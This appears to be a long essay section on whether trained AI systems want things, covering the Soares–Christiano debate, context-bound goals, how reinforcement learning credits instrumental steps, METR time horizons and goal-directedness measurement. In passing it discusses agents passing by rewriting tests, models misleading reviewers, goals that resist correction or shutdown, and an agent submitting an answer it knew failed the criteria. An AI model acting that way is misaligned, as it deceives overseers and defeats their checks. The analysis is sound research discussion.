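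That is a fair defence of the title. It doesn't support the warning about shutdown, because a system that can do long tasks may now count as wanting things even if it stops as soon as someone tells it to. All the alarming parts of the conclusion have to come from the separate claims that training produces the wrong targets and that people can't correct them. Christiano also said that if the post meant only this, it didn't answer the people it was addressed to. They had said that models don't seem to have preferences about their own training, or preferences that stay the same over time. They hadn't denied that a prompted model can pursue a goal.

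### A chain of short-run judgements

A company can finish a ten-year project even if most of its employees never think beyond their next review. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has used corporations to argue that a system can achieve a long-run result without its main components wanting that result. For example, a program could prompt a model for the action that would now do most to bring about X, have another part of the system carry out that action, and prompt the model again once the results are in. The system could still bring about X even if the model wanted only to give a good answer, or wanted nothing.

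Another commenter doubted that companies work without wanting, because employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own bosses, and so on up. Greenblatt accepted this but replied that these wants needn't be long-run, and that how dangerous a want is depends heavily on its horizon. An employee who wants a good review on Friday has little reason to spend years secretly building up influence.

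The rebuttal is right that the parts of a company need motives. But that isn't enough for Soares's argument to support a conclusion about the goals inside a trained model, and a company's project can have a much longer horizon than most of the people working on it do.

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, proposes deliberately dividing work among AI systems. Some would propose plans, others would help people compare them, others would carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, and others would monitor the results. Drexler thinks this could work for projects of any size, and that smarter systems would do better work in every role.

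But a long-run aim still has to exist somewhere. In Drexler's scheme, it belongs to the people who choose between plans. If they let a program choose instead, the whole system will pursue X as persistently as anything Soares describes, even if no model inside it has a long-run goal. One commenter illustrates this by drawing a box around the model, which contains nothing worrying, and a larger box around the model and its harness, which might contain something well described as wanting X. Using such a program is safer than using a model with a persistent goal because someone can open the program and change X, but that protection disappears if the system can stop them or if nobody is watching.

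How the model judges each action also matters. Commenters on Soares's post warned that a model asked for the output that will do most to bring about X might choose one that tricks the person reading it. Giving a single answer is a very short task, but the model would be choosing that answer for its distant effects. A model asked instead for a plan that a well-informed expert would approve of would not have this reason to mislead its reader. Greenblatt suggested rewarding a model for how good each hour of its work looks to a human reviewer, which is one way to try to make it judge actions in this safer way, though it might perform less well.

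### Goals that apply only in context

A chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board. One commenter saw this as a dilemma for Soares. Either the program wants to win, so wanting tells us little about what a system will do in the wider world, or it doesn't, so a system can make long plans without wanting anything.

A reply in the same discussion was that a chess program wants to win within the limits of what it can perceive and do. It knows nothing about tables or people, whereas a system trained on everything humans have written would know about both. Drexler points to a different limit, which is that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all.

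Ngo argues that even a system with broad knowledge could have a goal that applies only within a normal context. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten, which might raise the chance of getting at least one by 1%. Ngo suggests that people don't do this because they may have other values, such as saving money, or because they may just be getting a coffee and never think to make as sure of it as possible.

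These reasons lead to different behaviour when the stakes are higher. If a coffee is worth £5 to someone, an extra 1% chance of getting it is worth 5p, much less than the price of nine more coffees. If the coffee were worth £1 million, the extra 1% would be worth £10,000, and a person who had held back only to save money would order all ten, but a person with a context-bound goal still might not. Ngo says that someone who wanted to put a cup on a table, and found that this required achieving world peace, would shrug and leave the cup where it was.

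Ngo's argument also applies to the goals a system learns in training. Suppose developers reward a system for solving maths problems, and it never has a chance during training to get more computers. It may learn the bounded goal of solving problems by thinking about them, or the goal of solving them by any available means, since both would earn the same reward. Ngo was unsure which to expect in general, but thought the bounded goal was more natural for tasks like solving a specific problem or managing a specific factory.

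Someone replied to Ngo that this is a difference in degree of agency. Two systems might both have the goal of proving a theorem, but one just thinks about the proof while the other first takes over the world's computers. The second is more dangerous because it considers a wider range of plans, even though its goal is the same. On this view, a goal stays within its context only as long as the system doesn't think of plans outside it, and this limit will weaken as systems improve.

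Training that rewards persistence may also teach a system to look outside the normal context for solutions, especially on long tasks, because it has to try less usual methods when the usual ones fail. But people who are very good at overcoming obstacles don't generally commit crimes to meet a deadline, even when the idea occurs to them. A system can likewise consider a wide range of plans and still rule most of them out. Whether it does depends on what its training rewarded and penalised, as well as on how capable it is.

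Kokotajlo takes context-bound goals seriously too. For example, a company might maximise its profits in normal times but switch to disaster relief if a disaster struck nearby. It isn't balancing the two aims, or it would also give some of its profits to disaster relief elsewhere. Kokotajlo and two other forecasters gave probabilities of 80%, 90% and 80% that such "if-else" goals would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour.

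They don't find this reassuring. An agent's goals may be stable only in circumstances like those it was trained in, and in very unfamiliar ones it may act unpredictably but still highly competently. Kokotajlo also notes that an agent with different goals in different contexts could often achieve more of each goal by merging them into one compromise. So if a system can modify itself, its goals might not stay tied to particular contexts.

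In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that evolved creatures have drives that stay the same in every context and are tied to self-preservation, while the "goals" of digital systems are narrow targets that depend on context. Boudry says a language model will sit there for ever if nobody asks it anything. That is true of a bare model, but we can infer little from it about what an agent does in the hours after someone gives it a task. Boudry also describes these goals as programmed, but developers reward a language model's behaviour rather than program its goals. The same behaviour can come from a bounded goal or an unbounded one, as with Ngo's maths problems.

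### How the predictions have fared

When Soares wrote the post in 2023, AI was still bad at most long tasks. Models now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so we can now check some of what people expected.

Soares expected the ability to do long tasks and behavioural wanting to appear together, and said that finding one without the other would be a contradiction or at least extremely surprising. In the weak sense of "want", they did appear together. Codex, for example, kept getting around obstacles as it built a working design tool. But Christiano had already granted that the two would go together in this sense, and we can't tell from such a run whether the agent also has a persistent goal.

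Christiano asked Soares to name a task that AI wouldn't be able to do before it wanted things, and predicted that Soares would still be writing this kind of post after AI had made research and development ten times faster. The book hasn't made the thesis easier to test. According to *Resources for Chapter 3* on its website, building AIs that can do "sufficiently impressive things" will tend to make them want things, but the page doesn't specify how impressive those things must be. Another commenter on the original post thought that if language models can do something without wanting anything, that mostly shows the task was easier than it looked. If every success can be explained this way, none can count as evidence against the thesis.

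Alex Turner, an AI researcher who was sceptical of Soares's argument, made the most precise forecasts. Turner gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookstore. If so, Turner was 85% confident that AIs basically as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Both forecasts are hard to score. *AutoFiction*, a project that hosts 41 AI-written books and collects readers' comments on them, notes that most tests of AI fiction use short pieces, which are weak evidence of whether a model can write a whole book. Its own early readers found interesting descriptions and concepts but also had criticisms, and they weren't making the blind comparison Turner had in mind. There was also no agreed way to measure how tool-like a system is, which one commenter had called almost the whole crux of the disagreement.

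Turner also predicted that a new defence of MIRI's views would appear by the same date, and one appeared two months before it. *Computers Don't Want*, a Computational Complexity blog post from 1 October 2025, discusses the book's argument that people can reason about AI as though it had desires.

Turner also predicted that most real-world agency would come from harnesses that told a model to plan, criticise its work and try again, and not from the model itself. This looks about half right, since the harness helped Codex a lot but some of the skill is now in the model's weights. A commenter expected people to turn any question-answering system into an agent as soon as they could, because agents are more useful. That prediction has been more accurate, judging by how many products in the AI Agent Index are recent.

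In 2023, people designed the loops that kept language-model agents on target, and they could read the agents' intermediate goals in their written reasoning. Greenblatt's position included the caveat that this would no longer hold if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning and most of an agent's power came from it. Developers now do a lot of reinforcement learning, but it is less clear whether most of the power comes from it, since Rufus-Air's coding-agent stage added little to what the model could already do.

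## How reinforcement learning can produce instrumental behaviour

*Instrumental behaviour* means doing something because it makes a later success possible, rather than for an immediate reward. Reinforcement learning (RL) can produce it even if nobody demonstrates the early steps or rewards them directly. In much current training, for example, a coding agent receives a reward only at the end of a task, yet it learns to read files and write test scripts along the way.

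Butlin explains how reinforcement learning (RL) can produce instrumental behaviour by comparing it with supervised learning. In supervised learning, the feedback on each output gives the right answer for that input and, as with AlexNet, the output has no effect on what comes next. An RL system gets a number that reflects how well it did but doesn't specify what it should have done, and its action helps determine the situation it faces next. To score well over a whole episode, it has to learn which actions are rewarded immediately and also how to reach situations where a lot of reward is available.

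Butlin's main example is DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari games about as well as people do. DQN received screen pixels as its input and changes in the game score as its reward. A move that leaves the score unchanged may be the only way to reach the part of a game with the most points. DQN did not receive the true value of such a move, so it had to estimate it from points it scored later.

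### Waiting for a larger reward

DQN makes these estimates with a method called Q-learning. For each situation s and action a, Q(s, a) is an estimate of how much reward will follow if the system takes that action. After acting, the system calculates how far off its estimate was:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received, γ is the discount factor, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. The system then corrects the old estimate by a fraction of this error. The fraction is called the *learning rate*.

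Suppose that in state 1 a system can either grab or wait. Grabbing gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Waiting gives a reward of 0 and leads to state 2, where the system can collect a reward of 10 before the episode ends. Let the learning rate be 0.5, γ be 0.9, and every estimate start at 0.

The first time the system waits, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate for waiting doesn't change. It then collects the 10, and its estimate for collecting rises to 5. The second time it waits, it reaches a state whose estimated value is now 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for waiting rises by half of that, to 2.25.

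| Times the system has waited and collected | Estimate for waiting | Estimate for collecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Very many | 9 | 10 |

The estimate for grabbing can never exceed 1, so after the second patient run waiting has the higher estimate. Waiting has still never produced a reward itself, and its value comes entirely from the state it leads to. In a longer chain of actions, credit would move back one step further with each successful run.

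The result depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.05, the estimate for waiting tends to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the system ends up taking the 1. The two choices are equally good at γ = 0.1.

Learning to wait also depends on exploration. After one try at each option, the estimate for grabbing is 0.5 and the estimate for waiting is still 0. If the system always chose the option with the higher estimate, it would keep grabbing and never learn that waiting is nine times as good. To learn this, it has to keep trying options with lower estimates.

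Other RL methods reach the same result in different ways. In Monte Carlo control, the system plays each episode to the end, records the reward that followed each action, and averages over many episodes. After one episode in which the system waits, its estimate for waiting would be 9, because the 10 came later in that episode. The system doesn't need to represent which state waiting leads to. R-Max, a model-based method, learns where each action leads and how much reward each state brings, then searches a fixed number of steps ahead for the best sequence of actions. It would wait because it predicts the 10.

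In some RL problems, a system can't get more reward by first setting up a better situation. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, for example, a system learns which of several levers gives the most reward, but pulling a lever doesn't change the situation it faces next. Butlin therefore doesn't generally count systems that solve these problems as agents.

### One score for a whole attempt

Of these methods, Monte Carlo control is the closest to how developers now train LLMs. Like the Rufus-Air team's training on mathematics problems, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) compares each attempt's final score with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. It then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation:

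relative score = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose a model makes four attempts to fix a bug and only one succeeds. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful attempt is 0.75 above the average, so its relative score is 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73. Each failed attempt's relative score is about −0.58. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of GRPO in which every token of an attempt gets that attempt's relative score.

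Suppose the successful attempt began with a short script that reproduced the bug. The script didn't fix anything, but each of its tokens gets the same +1.73 as the tokens in the line that fixed the bug. Training therefore makes the model more likely to begin with such a script next time.

A single success can't show whether the script helped, because every step in the attempt gets the same credit, including pointless detours. The difference between useful and useless steps appears only over many attempts. Suppose half of all attempts begin with the script, and 40% of those succeed, compared with 10% of the rest. The overall success rate is 25%, so the average relative score is about (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +0.35 for attempts with the script and −0.35 for those without it. A detour that doesn't affect success has an average relative score of zero. Training therefore favours the script because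 it makes success more likely, although the calculation doesn't identify the script or represent its effects.

The calculation also doesn't depend on why an attempt succeeded. If the successful attempt passed by rewriting the tests, finding the test file would also get +1.73, and the model would learn to look for it. Developers have to block such routes in advance. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce the results of research papers and blocked its access to the original authors' code so that it couldn't copy the answer.

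### Why long tasks are harder to learn from

As tasks get longer, successes become rarer. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, can't recover from a mistake, and attempts each task eight times. On a task with 100 steps, 37% of attempts succeed, and about 97% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. On a task with 500 steps, only 0.7% of attempts succeed, so about 95% of groups contain only failures, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

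Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan trips within a budget and other constraints. The model produced a fully acceptable plan for 25.9% of test requests after training on 1,000 hard requests, and for 49.9% after training on 1,000 requests of mixed difficulty. The easier requests let it succeed often enough to learn the basics.

Even when some attempts succeed, a single score carries less information about each step when an attempt has more steps. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) write in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, that spreading credit evenly over dozens of actions "systematically mis-attributes success and failure" to steps that didn't cause them. Useful steps still receive more credit on average, but it takes more attempts to distinguish them from the rest.

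Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) saw this misattribution in *Thinking vs. Doing* while training agents to use websites. They kept only the successful attempts and trained the model to repeat everything it had done in them. When they allowed up to 20 actions per attempt, the agent at first associated going back and clicking random links with high reward, and it took several rounds of training to recover. Agents limited to five actions learned faster but often gave up too soon when later allowed more time.

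Long attempts also make training slow, and each one yields only a single number as feedback. Liu and colleagues say that reproducing a paper can take their agent more than 12 hours, which makes it infeasible to train on complete attempts.

### Lengthening the task gradually

One remedy is to begin with short attempts and extend them as the model improves. Liu and colleagues did this with time limits when they trained KLong, an agent with 106 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate thousands of recordings of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, reproducing papers. They then used RL, raising the time limit from two hours to four and then six, while another model graded KLong's code against a detailed marking scheme.

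| Stage of training | Score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing papers |
|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 38.63 |
| Imitation of long recordings | 55.92 |
| RL with a two-hour limit | 57.29 |
| RL with a four-hour limit | 58.65 |
| RL with a six-hour limit | 62.59 |

RL added 6.67 points in total, and the longest limit brought the largest gain. Some of that gain may just come from further training, since each stage builds on the one before. Imitation added 17.29 points and raised the average number of turns the agent took from 115 to 733, so KLong seems to have learned most of its persistence by copying a model that already had it.

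RL's effect carried over slightly to other tasks. After RL, KLong solved 62.8% of the software issues in SWE-bench Verified, up from 60.8%, and 23 of 300 security tasks, up from 15.

Shen and colleagues lengthened attempts by number of actions instead of time. They raised the limit from 10 to 20 and then 30 over successive rounds, and compared the result with training at a fixed limit. The success rates on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites, were:

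- no additional training: 55.8%
- a fixed limit of 10 actions: 59.1%
- a fixed limit of 30 actions: 45.2%
- a limit that grew from 10 to 30: 64.8%

Training with the long limit from the start made the model worse than no training at all, but reaching the same limit gradually helped. This is good evidence that the length of the attempts can itself spoil the learning.

The agent's behaviour changed as the limit rose. One task was to find the baking temperature in an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews. Early in training, the agent tended to stick with the first recipe it found. Later, it tried one recipe, hit a pop-up it couldn't close, tried another that gave no temperature, and went back to the list to find a third. Going back to the list is instrumental behaviour because it earns no reward, and it became more common over the course of RL.

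Another remedy is to reward partial success. Wu and colleagues compared a reward given only for complete success with one that also counted how many of a trip's requirements the plan met. Their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, succeeded 60.9% of the time with the first reward and 62.8% with the second. They conclude that feedback on outcomes alone is insufficient, since rewarding only complete success didn't give the best result at any of the three model sizes they tried. That conclusion seems too strong, because this reward had raised the largest model's success rate from 19.7% to 60.9% and was never more than about three points behind the best alternative. But the tasks are fairly short, since the recordings that the models first imitated contain about nine tool calls each.

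The more detailed reward also lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated questions that it had to answer with a search tool, from 41.9% to 36.7%. Accuracy under the outcome-only reward was 38.7%.

Developers can also score each step separately. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which this worked better than scoring only final answers to maths problems, but it needed 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. Much recent research is therefore on ways to get feedback on each step without human judges.

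### What RL adds to pretraining

It is hard to tell how much planning ability comes from RL if nobody knows what was in a model's pretraining data. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on data they generated with their own program. In their toy world, the model must make a target item by combining other items in the right order. The three domains are called fantasy alchemy, livestock farming and electronic assembly. Short tasks take up to five steps, medium ones six to eight, and long ones nine or more.

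A model pretrained only on short tasks solved 89.8% of new short tasks, 0.4% of middle-length ones and none of the long ones. It had learned to carry out individual steps but couldn't chain many of them together. When Men and colleagues added all the middle-length examples and half of the long ones to the pretraining data, the model solved 74.8% of long tasks. In this experiment, the model learned to pursue a distant result through imitation, before any RL.

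They then applied GRPO to models whose pretraining data contained different mixtures of good and poor planning. This RL used only alchemy tasks, with one reward at the end. The figures are average success rates over all three domains and all three lengths:

| Planning in the pretraining data | Before RL | After RL on short tasks | After RL on middle-length tasks | After RL on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
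| All good | 79.3% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Good and poor equally | 26.1% | 36.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Twice as much poor as good | 15.2% | 22.6% | 14.9% | 13.6% |

RL made almost no difference when all the planning examples were good. It helped a lot when good and poor planning were equally common, because some attempts used good planning and those attempts succeeded more often. When most examples were poor, RL helped only on short tasks. On longer tasks, successes were so rare that there was almost no training signal, and in some runs the early updates were zero.

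Men and colleagues conclude that RL mostly selects good ways of planning that the model already learned in pretraining. This would fit the small gain from Rufus-Air's coding-agent stage. However, a crafting game is very different from software engineering, and developers of large models apply far more RL than this.

After RL on middle-length alchemy tasks, the model with the evenly mixed data also improved on middle-length farming tasks, from 9.7% to 31.3%, although RL had included no farming. It seems to have learned general habits, such as checking what the target requires before acting. If useful habits can transfer between kinds of task, harmful ones might too.

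The same study tested a way to get feedback on each step without human judges. A teacher model that could solve every task in the alchemy domain compared its own predictions with each token the student wrote in its attempts. For the model with mostly poor examples, this raised the average to 33.8% when training used long tasks, whereas GRPO left it at 13.6%.

The method depends on having a suitable teacher. The evenly mixed model scored 31.5% when its teacher knew different recipes from the student, compared with 41.4% when the teacher knew the same recipes, although both teachers were perfect. A company training the world's most capable model has no better model to use as a teacher. Copying a teacher also reduces variety. Given eight tries at each task, a student trained by GRPO solved 55.3% of the tasks at least once, while one with a matching teacher solved 46.7%.

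### Turner's objection

Alex Turner thinks people infer too much from the vocabulary of reinforcement learning (RL). RL researchers call whatever they train an "agent". Textbooks already used the word this way in 1995, long before anyone trained large neural networks with RL, so it doesn't reflect any discovery about what RL does to them. Turner compares this use of "agent" to a detective calling one of the suspects "the criminal", and prefers the neutral word "policy".

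Turner also objects to the idea that a system trained on reward must have reward as a goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of a system rewarded for picking up rubbish. In Turner's view, the reward strengthens whatever processes led to it, such as recognising rubbish, moving towards it and putting it away, rather than measuring how good it is to have the rubbish put away. On this account, the trained system need not have reward as a goal.

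Turner's claim describes GRPO well. The number +1.73 only determines how training changes the weights, and the model that fixed the bug never receives it as an input. The claim is less convincing for Q-learning, where the system stores estimates of future reward and takes the action with the highest estimate. It is wrong for R-Max, which works out which sequence of actions will bring the most reward and carries it out.

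The disagreement is partly about which methods matter. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* sets out the dispute. Turner thinks systems aim at reward only under conditions too narrow to apply to powerful future systems, while the writer Gwern thinks they do so under a broad range of RL algorithms. The question asks for proofs or experiments that would show which conditions lead systems to aim at reward.

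I don't think the mechanics of GRPO settle this either way. A capable model has been trained on a lot of text about how companies train AI, and could infer that it is probably being scored. If aiming for a high score helped it on many different tasks, training would strengthen that aim, as it would any other process that led to success.

A policy might behave instrumentally through a set of learned reactions, without looking ahead. For example, it could have learned to run the tests after editing code and to go back when a page doesn't have the answer. Butlin would still count it as an agent, but it may be unable to find another approach when these reactions fail.

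Shen and colleagues report that their agent often made the mistake of returning to a search engine when something went wrong, even on sites with good filters of their own. On GitHub it succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the agent trained with a fixed limit of ten actions. In one case it had to find a code repository from 2022. It found one from 2021, noted that the date didn't meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway.

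Reactions alone may not be enough for long tasks, however. Men and colleagues pretrained one version of their model to choose each action directly, and another to write out how items combine before acting. The second version was ahead by 9.4 percentage points on short tasks and 45.8 on long ones. So if developers select for success on long tasks, they probably favour policies that work out the consequences of actions. But both versions learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show that RL produces this kind of planning.

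One reply to Turner is that there is still a real difference between RL and imitation, even though "agent" is a loaded word. In pretraining, every token has a right answer, so if a model developed a goal that changed its predictions, the next few examples would correct it. RL rewards any sequence of actions that ends in success, which leaves more room for a model to develop internal goals. When rewards are sparse, a model also has to learn instrumental behaviour to get any reward at all, and something like an internal goal that lasts for many steps would help it do that.

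The reply seems right that the methods differ in how much they constrain a model. But a model learns less when rewards are rarer. In the experiment by Men and colleagues, the models that received the least useful feedback from GRPO hardly changed, and they didn't develop surprising goals. The reply is strongest when a model succeeds often enough to learn but nobody checks how it succeeds. It is weaker if developers switch to feedback on every step, although a student model that copies a teacher could then pick up whatever aims the teacher has.

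Turner allows that RL might produce agency, and regards three facts as weak evidence that it does. Developers use RL for tasks that seem to call for agency, such as games and robotics. RL can reinforce behaviour that nobody knows how to demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. And a policy's current behaviour affects what it will be trained on next. Turner also counts it as evidence that animals seem to learn by something like RL and that some of them, including humans, sometimes pursue goals.

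Turner leans towards the view that RL combines abilities from pretraining and directs them towards goals, but is not confident of this. Turner also does not think RL is much more dangerous than other ways of adjusting a model's weights. A model that has only been pretrained might seek power too.

Butlin gives an example of how instrumental behaviour could build on abilities from pretraining. A chatbot trained on human dialogue might be good at predicting how a user will respond to a remark. If it could also judge which of the resulting conversations would be better, and choose its words accordingly, it would be acting for the sake of later outcomes. The ability to predict responses comes from pretraining, and RL is an obvious way to train the chatbot to judge conversations and act on those judgements.

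### Where the credit stops

This credit stays within an episode. Suppose the system in state 1 had a third option, investing, which gives a reward of 0, ends the episode and makes a reward of 100 available at the start of the next one. Because the episode has ended, no later state can pass credit back, and the estimate for investing stays at 0. GRPO has the same limit, so a coding agent doesn't score higher for acquiring computing power to use after its task is finished.

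In longer episodes, more kinds of preparation can increase an agent's reward. An agent that has six hours to reproduce a paper can benefit from spending the first hour building good tools. If a developer trained an agent to run a simulated shop for a year and scored it on the final profit, the agent could raise its score by building up cash and bargaining power early in the year. The profit score would indirectly reward the agent for acquiring resources, even if the developer never rewarded that directly.

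Reward also can't distinguish between aims that lead to the same behaviour during the episode, such as the three that Agent-3 might have while rewriting the payroll software. An agent that runs the shop well out of habit would get the same score as one that does so to gain influence later. Which agent training produces depends on what the model learned in pretraining and which aim is easier for a neural network to learn, neither of which the reward formula determines.

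## Evidence that trained models plan and pursue the goals they are given

A model can earn the same reward by habit or by planning, so researchers have to study the trained model to find out which it is doing. Some test whether it uses the abilities it has, and others look inside the network for plans. But most of the published evidence is simpler and concerns the length of the tasks a model can finish.

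### How long a task models can finish

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's *50% time horizon*, which METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of task it completes half the time. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time t:

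chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) uses the same two numbers to work out the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose h is 12 hours. With β = 1, the 80% horizon is 12 hours × 1/4, or 3 hours. With β = 0.5, it is 12 hours × 1/16, or 45 minutes. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliable they are on short tasks.

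The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one 1,000-hour task, because people could divide the problems among themselves. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

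The horizon has grown faster than even specialists expected. In January 2026, the longest horizon of any model was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that this forecast already looked much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is METR's latest update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

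The highest of these figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least once, so few hard tasks remained to show where its limit was. The human times are also uncertain. METR's January 2026 set had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set, and the November update added much longer tasks.

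In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in METR's human completion times through to the results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

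Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI. Using the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. A steady doubling time therefore doesn't mean that each doubling was the same amount of progress. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

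*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested agents on less tidy work. It gave them real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores on the same benchmark of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra, which can do software tasks that take a person a week, still falls short on about four in five freelance projects.

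### Ability and the use of ability

Success at a long task is some evidence of agency, since a fixed routine would rarely get past unforeseen obstacles. But a success rate doesn't measure how much of its ability the agent used. A highly skilled agent that makes only a partial effort can get the same score as a less skilled one that does everything it can.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its effort had varied at random between attempts, mixed results should have been more common. Success seems to have depended mostly on whether GPT-5 had the particular skills a task required.

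An agent can also pass a test without doing the task the test was meant to check. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench comes from weak tests or from answers that had leaked into the training data. METR uses software and then human reviewers to check suspicious attempts before it calculates a horizon. This makes its scores better evidence that the agent did the task, but it still doesn't separate the agent's skill from its effort.

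### Measuring whether a model uses what it has

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it like this:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

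A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

For example, suppose the goal is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, and that two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Model A is bad at measuring blocks, so it could average at most 16.5 cm, and it does. Model B measures well enough to average 17.5 cm, but it averages 16.75 cm.

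- Model A: (16.5 − 15) ÷ (16.5 − 15) = 1
- Model B: (16.75 − 15) ÷ (17.5 − 15) = 0.7

Model B builds the taller tower, but model A is more goal-directed.

The difficult part is working out how well a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues did this by testing each ability separately. In their simulated world, blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and a model can measure each one any number of times. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so a single measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 measurements by about 0.2 cm.

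The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, adding errors of that size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these simulated towers is what the model should reach if it measures as carefully during the larger task as it does when it only has to measure.

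There were four tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower it can from two of them |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, say how to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, and also build the towers, though one action in five may be replaced by a random one and random text from Wikipedia sometimes interrupts |
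| Combined | Do all of this without being told the heights |

Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on every task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks. Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. One of its readings, 11.32 cm, was taller than any block could be.

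Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to making full use of their abilities, and the experiment doesn't rule out that they did. Neither did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but both built towers about as accurately in that task as when told exactly what to build. A more able model isn't necessarily more goal-directed. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were almost perfect at building a specified set of towers, but no better than the other models when they also had to decide what to build.

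The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on all four tasks. In a further test, the models had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapsed partway through. The more goal-directed models were generally more inclined to start again, although the Gemini models didn't fit this pattern. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what its measuring ability allowed.

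A low score could have causes other than a lack of effort. A lack of understanding is an unlikely one, because Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always realised that repeated measurements would help. The loss of accuracy that long inputs can cause didn't explain the results either. They also raise the possibility that developers had trained the models to be brief and to finish promptly, in which case a model might be balancing its task against a habit of finishing quickly.

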